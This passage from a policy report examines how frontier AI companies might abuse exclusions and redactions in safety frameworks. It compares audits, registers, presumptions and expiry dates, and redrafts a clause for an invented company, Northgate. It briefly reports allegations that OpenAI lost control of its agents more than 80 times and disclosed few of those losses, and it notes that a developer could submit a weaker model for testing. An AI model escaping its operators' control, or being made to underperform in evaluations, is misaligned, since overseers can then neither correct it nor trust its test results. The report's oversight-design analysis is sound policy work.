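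Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential.

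But an employee with a concern also has to be able to reach Apollo. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

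If Transluce objects to a redaction, it can complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the full findings whatever OpenAI removes from the public version. This is an improvement on Anthropic's arrangement, which lets the company redact unilaterally, according to Bot Mutiny. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising too little oversight.

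Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that OpenAI's safety claims were wrong, because customers may be relying on those claims in the meantime.

These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for misuse, the scope was intentionally narrow and METR had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. The new arrangement still falls short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce was due to start only in early December, so its right to report refusals is untested.

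### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

Anthropic justifies its redactions partly on safety grounds. If a competitor with weaker safeguards learns how to train better models, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner and in the hands of a less careful developer. This argument is strongest for methods, because a rival that knows which of twenty techniques worked can skip the nineteen that failed. Even a single number can help a rival. If it shows that one kind of training produces most of Anthropic's gains, the rival can shift its spending there without knowing the details.

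The case for withholding is much weaker for some of what Anthropic left out in August. The admission that the speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two describes no method. Rivals would have learned little from it beyond the sentence Anthropic had already published, but regulators could have seen that the company might be past its own warning threshold.

Companies also change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. In October Anthropic listed compute and training information among the things it couldn't share freely, but in December it published its data on model progress and training compute. This data may not be what it redacted in November, so those redactions may still have been necessary. But "compute information" is evidently too broad a category to justify a redaction without further explanation.

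Companies usually have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to redact their methods. Keeping a training technique secret slows rivals and protects Anthropic's sales, and if the secrecy does reduce the danger, it doesn't matter which motive came first. When information would embarrass the company but wouldn't help a competitor, only the commercial reason applies. Anthropic's stated reason wouldn't cover that case, and Apollo's terms forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But a company could still give a different reason, and readers couldn't check whether a rival could use the redacted passage without seeing it.

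A few outsiders can see what a company withholds from the public. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may know whether one company's supposed secret is already known at the other, but it can't explain this publicly without revealing the secret. The AI Office can make the same comparison across the Model Reports it receives, if its small staff has time. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. None of these readers trains frontier models, so fear of helping rivals is a poor reason to refuse them, although each extra copy could leak.

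## Which designs make exclusions hard to abuse?

The best evidence supports independent audits in which the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor. In a randomised trial in India, a reform based on that idea cut false reports by 80% and reduced pollution. Most other designs are plausible in theory but have little evidence from practice, and frontier AI companies have hardly tried any of them in full. Larger fines also help, if someone can discover the abuse.

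### What a company gains by cheating

A company gains from an unjustified exclusion when

C > q × F + R

C is the cost of complying, q is the chance that a regulator catches the company and penalises it, F is the penalty, and R is the expected loss of reputation.

Suppose the filter would cost Northgate, the invented AI company, $20 million, mostly in delayed sales, and Northgate expects no loss of reputation from leaving it off. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so Northgate would save $19 million by leaving the filter off, even if it were certain to pay that penalty once. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying that is an expected loss of $60 million, three times the cost of the filter, and any chance above about 3.3% would be enough to deter the company.

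The probability q is the chance that somebody notices an unjustified exclusion, multiplied by the chance that a regulator then shows it was unjustified. If outsiders notice half of all unjustified exclusions and the regulator wins one in five of those cases, q is 10%.

The formula leaves out a lot, including other laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California, in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, wants OpenAI to pay $2,500 for each violation and surrender any profits it made from them. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. It would take 8,000 violations at $2,500 each to match Northgate's $20 million. If a company had to surrender its profits but was caught only one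 time in ten, it would still keep nine-tenths of its gains on average. The penalty would have to be ten times the gain to cancel them.

The formula also assumes that the company knows about its own lapses. According to the complaint by the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it. A fine can't deter a lapse that nobody in the company has noticed, though it may lead the company to look harder.

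The formula also leaves out the harm to the public. A penalty large enough to frighten every company could push an honest one into installing a useless filter. Companies respond to the law less reliably than the formula implies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a review of 106 studies, found that laws had only a small deterrent effect on companies.

### A closed list of reasons

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes voluntary standards for reporting a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people. Under its foundation standard, GRI (2021), a company that leaves out a required item may give only one of four reasons, and each needs its own explanation:

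| Reason for omission | What the company must explain |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | Why the item does not apply |
| Legal prohibition | The specific prohibition |
| Confidentiality | The specific constraint |
| Information unavailable or incomplete | What is missing and why, what the company is doing to get it, and by when |

The company lists every omission in a public index. It can't omit certain items, and it should use the last two reasons only in exceptional cases.

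A closed list of permitted reasons makes it easier to prove that an exclusion is unjustified. "We considered it unnecessary" isn't on the list, so a regulator could reject that reason without arguing about whether it was true.

The record is discouraging, however. GRI's *Sector Program review* (2024) examined 36 reports from oil, coal and farming companies. The companies generally gave a reason for leaving out a whole topic, but they did so less often for individual items within a topic, and they often didn't explain the reason they gave. Some claimed to report "in accordance with" the standards without following the rules for making that claim. The sample wasn't representative, but GRI had little motive to exaggerate the failings of its own system. According to The Conversation, researchers found that half of a report by the mining company Rio Tinto, prepared under GRI's earlier guidelines,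 rested on missing or unexplained information.

A closed list therefore does little without enforcement. It can also fail if one reason is broad enough to be used in place of the others. Northgate could use "not applicable" for almost anything it wanted to skip, and SB 53 includes trade secrets in its list of grounds for redaction.

### Required contents for an explanation

Rule-makers can also specify the facts that an explanation must contain, as Britain's FRC does with its five elements. For a missing AI safeguard, the useful facts would be the criterion, the date the company set it, the comparison it made, the result, and what it is doing about the risk instead. Such a rule would have required Northgate to disclose its misleading comparison.

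Requiring specific reasons makes abuse easier to prove. A date or a test result can be false in a way that a vague reason can't, and SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk. The British research shows that readers can tell specific explanations from empty ones, but not that requiring specific ones makes companies more honest. Companies may learn to fill in every field with true but irrelevant facts. Still, the requirement adds little work for a company with a good reason, because it already has the relevant facts.

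### Coverage presumed until rebutted

Under a rebuttable presumption, a rule covers a company or product unless the company proves otherwise. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that an online service above certain size thresholds is an important gateway and therefore has extra duties. A company can dispute this, but its arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024).

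The European Commission has responded to such arguments in three ways, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* explains. It immediately accepted Samsung's case for its web browser. It rejected ByteDance's case for TikTok without opening a full investigation, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision. It investigated Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising) for about five months and agreed that none was a gateway. It also promised to keep monitoring those four services, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services*.

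Five of these six services escaped, which suggests that a presumption can leave room for honest exceptions. It is also hard to rebut when a company's case is weak. Pinsent Masons reads the ByteDance ruling as confirming that the presumption can carry significant weight.

The main advantage of a rebuttable presumption is that a company gains nothing by staying silent. In New York, by contrast, an employer that files nothing about its hiring software looks the same as one with nothing to file. But someone other than the company has to judge the rebuttal. American federal agencies judge their own rebuttals, which makes the presumption in their guidance much weaker.

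### Approval before use

A regulator can also require companies to get permission before they use an exclusion. If Northgate leaves its filter off without permission, the regulator only has to prove that Northgate never got approval, not that its reason was bad. Northgate also has to wait for the regulator's decision before it can profit from the exclusion, whereas Meta profited for years under the GDPR while the regulator was still deciding.

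The Digital Markets Act works roughly like this: a service above the thresholds is covered unless the Commission agrees to exempt it. In frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is the EU's presumption for models above 10^25 operations, which is too new to have much of a record. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

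Approval can become a formality, as seems to have happened in 2024, when nine in ten of the riskier federal AI uses received extensions. It can also become a bottleneck. If companies requested 100 exclusions a year and each took an official three weeks to examine, the work would occupy nearly seven people, about a fifth of the EU unit that evaluates models. A regulator would do better to require approval only for the most dangerous exclusions, such as removing a safeguard against biological weapons.

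### Expiry dates

An exclusion justified in March may be wrong by October, when the model has new tools. An expiry date makes the company justify the exclusion again, and it limits how much the company can save from a single approval. If leaving the filter off saves Northgate $20 million a year, a permanent exclusion saves it $100 million over five years, while one that lapses after a year saves it $20 million.

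METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains wording that a drafter could adapt, though it is a template for an imaginary developer and not a statement of what METR thinks is ideal. The developer fully reassesses its most capable models at least every six months and runs lighter tests at fixed points, for example before giving a model new tools or letting new teams use it. The template still includes exceptions from the EU Code, including the one for "similarly safe or safer" models.

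No study in this field shows that expiry dates reduce abuse. Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law* describes a weaker measure in SB 53, a yearly review of the company's framework. But a company can review its framework and keep every exception in it. British companies repeated the same poor explanations year after year, so renewing an exception should require new evidence as well as a signature.

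### Public registers

A public register makes exclusions easier to notice. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI, which allowed Brookings to find the law enforcement tools that the Justice Department had relabelled. For much the same reason, the EU kept its register of systems that providers declare not high-risk. METR's table of redacted evidence served a similar purpose for a single report. In GRI's review, people who use sustainability reports said the index of omissions reduced cherry-picking, while some companies called it an unnecessary burden.

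A register misses any company that thinks it has nothing to enter, so it works better alongside a presumption of coverage. A public register could also help attackers by showing which models have no biological filter. In such cases, the company could give the regulator the full entry and publish only the exclusion's existence, general type and expiry date.

### Independent audits

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

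1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover real measurements.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings were just below it. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new system than at other plants, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

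The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, and they had risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for extreme readings. This fits the formula, because the audits raised q where F was already large.

Gujarat's old audit system also had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers and forbids fees that depend on the result, which is a good start. But Gujarat's experience suggests that such safeguards may achieve little if the company still chooses and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's work.

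The researchers couldn't tell which of the four changes mattered most, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI results are harder to recheck, because an engineer can measure smoke again the following week, while repeating a trial of a model's biological help may take months. An auditor can more easily check whether Northgate ran the trial and what it compared the model with.

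For exclusions, the auditor also needs a list of what the company left out. Suppose Northgate claims 30 exclusions, three of them unjustified, and an auditor picks six at random to examine closely. The auditor has about a 50% chance of picking at least one unjustified exclusion. That risk would worry a company facing a $600 million fine, but would make little difference if the fine were $1 million.

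### Rules that look to substance

Tax authorities have long dealt with schemes that follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Since 2010, section 7701(o) of the US tax code has denied the benefits of certain transactions unless they change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose apart from saving federal income tax. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. An AI law could likewise double the fine for an unjustified exclusion if the company had kept it off the register.

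In a more recent case under the Digital Markets Act, Apple argued that its five App Stores, for devices from the iPhone to the Apple TV, were separate services, which could have affected whether they met the size thresholds. The General Court held that they were one service because they shared the same essential purpose of connecting app developers with users, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA*. Similarly, a regulator could treat Northgate's "update" as a new model if users can do much more with it.

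SB 53 defines a company's affiliates by substance, using control "directly or indirectly" as the test, in the text archived by ETO AGORA. This would probably cover the orphan subsidiaries McBarnet describes, but perhaps not the fifty-fifty ventures that replaced them. A broad rule is also harder on honest companies, which can't be sure in advance what a court will call avoidance.

### Protected reporting by staff

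Outsiders can't see an exclusion that nobody wrote down, but Northgate's biologists know which comparison their managers dropped. The public may know much less than the company does. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators.

SB 53 requires an anonymous channel for warnings. It also bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks, according to the National Law Review. The ban doesn't cover contractors. An employee who sues over retaliation can win only court orders and attorneys' fees, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes. Someone who loses $2 million in unvested shares might therefore get the job back but no compensation for the shares.

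Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. A frontier AI law could offer employees a similar share of the fine. But SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and a share of that is little to someone risking a career in AI.

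### Redrafting one clause

Suppose Northgate's framework says, "Safeguards apply where appropriate." Six changes make the clause much harder to abuse:

1. **Name the safeguard and make it the default.** "The biological filter runs on every model that anyone outside the training team can use."
2. **Close the list of reasons.** "Northgate may leave it off only if the model does nothing but transcribe speech, or if beginners with the model complete less than a quarter more of the stand-in task than beginners with a search engine."
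3. **Take the trial out of Northgate's hands.** "A laboratory that the regulator assigns runs the trial and applies the criterion in force when the trial began."
4. **Put the exclusion on record.** "Before release, Northgate registers the reason, the comparison, the result and any other protection it uses."
5. **Add an expiry date.** "The exclusion ends after six months, or as soon as the model gets new tools or further training."
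6. **Look to substance.** "A release counts as a new model if users can do materially more with it, whatever Northgate calls it and whoever trained it."

Under the old clause, the honest Northgate is right to leave the filter off because its model gives beginners no extra help, but outsiders can't tell. Under the new clause, it still leaves the filter off and can prove that the decision is right. To do so, it has to run a trial it would have run anyway, complete some extra paperwork, and repeat the work in six months.

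The evasive Northgate gets a bad result in its trial. Under the old clause, it compares the model with its previous one, decides that the filter isn't "appropriate" and saves $20 million. A regulator would have to argue about what "appropriate" means. Under the new clause, Northgate can't use that comparison, and the laboratory already has the trial result, so Northgate must install the filter, lie in the register or break the rule openly.

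Northgate might still profit from openly breaking the redrafted terms in California, because better drafting can't make up for a penalty that is too small. The redraft raises q almost to 1, but if F is $1 million, Northgate comes out $19 million ahead.

The new clause also has weaknesses. Northgate could give the laboratory a version of the model that performs worse than the one it sells, so the laboratory needs a way to confirm that the two match. An honest company could also fail by chance, since a trial with 30 people in each group can easily show a difference that isn't real. The clause should allow a second trial but count both results, so that Northgate can't keep repeating the trial until it passes.

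### Objections to stricter rules

Most of the work in the redrafted clause falls on companies that want an exclusion, and the developer of a speech transcriber needs to write only one line. Companies' complaints about paperwork are sometimes fair. In GRI's interviews, companies said that their reports were already long and that data was costly to collect, and a few thought that too much detail would confuse readers. The work would be harder to justify for small developers, but these laws mostly don't cover them.

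Another objection is that strict rules will lock in bad science, which is why Ziosi and colleagues prefer flexibility combined with checks. The criterion of "a quarter more" in the redrafted clause could easily turn out to be wrong, which is a good argument against writing such numbers into a statute. It is a weaker argument against registers, expiry dates or audits, which work with any criterion and would produce the evidence needed to improve it. A rule can also let a company use a reason that isn't on the list if a regulator approves it first.

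Stricter terms may drive companies away from a voluntary scheme. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice even with its present exceptions. GRI addresses this problem with a second tier, which lets a company that can't meet all nine requirements report "with reference to" the standards by meeting three. That keeps more companies in the scheme, and readers can see which ones took the easier route. The EU's solution is stronger, because a company that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act.

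CSIS found that the strictest American state AI bills had failed, while lighter ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, though Illinois did pass an audit requirement. To get a bill passed, a drafter may have to choose two or three of these designs and give up the rest.

The hardest practical objection is that regulators may lack the expertise to judge an exclusion. This is most serious for prior approval, because an official who can't assess the evidence will either approve everything or delay everything. It is less serious for audits, because a regulator can hire outside experts to check a sample, as the Gujarat regulator did when it hired engineers to repeat some of the readings. But audits still require people who know how to do them. According to the California State Assembly analysis,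 an earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. That delay was sensible in 2025, though a frontier company can release many models in five years.

### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they reduce abuse. A low place doesn't mean that a design fails.

| Design | What it changes | Best evidence | Use in frontier AI |
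|---|---|---|---|
| Audits by assigned auditors, with repeat checks | Noticing and proving abuse (q) | Randomised trial on pollution | Untested; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Protected and paid reporting by staff | Noticing (q) | Comparison of fraud cases across industries | Protection only; payment untested |
| Presumed coverage, with a regulator judging rebuttals | Noticing and proving (q) | Decisions and court rulings on online services | In the AI Act, with little record |
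| Public registers | Noticing (q), reputation (R) | Relabelling found in federal AI inventories | Untested |
| Required contents | Proving (q) | Studies of British explanations, with no test of the requirement itself | Partly in the EU Code |
| Rules that look to substance | Proving (q) | Individual rulings, and known ways around them | SB 53's affiliate rule, untested in court |
| Closed list of reasons | Proving (q) | Small review that found poor compliance | SB 53's redaction grounds, untested |
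| Approval before use | Proving (q), gains from delay (C) | Mixed: real scrutiny in the EU, near-automatic extensions in US agencies | Largely untested |
| Expiry dates | How long the gain lasts (C) | No direct test | In parts of the EU Code, untested |

The top-ranked design is a package of measures because the Gujarat trial changed four things together. Wider research on corporate crime also favours combinations. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Among single approaches, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Combined approaches deterred offending consistently.

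None of these designs sets the size of the fine. Most of them work by raising q, so they would do much more under the EU's penalties than under California's.
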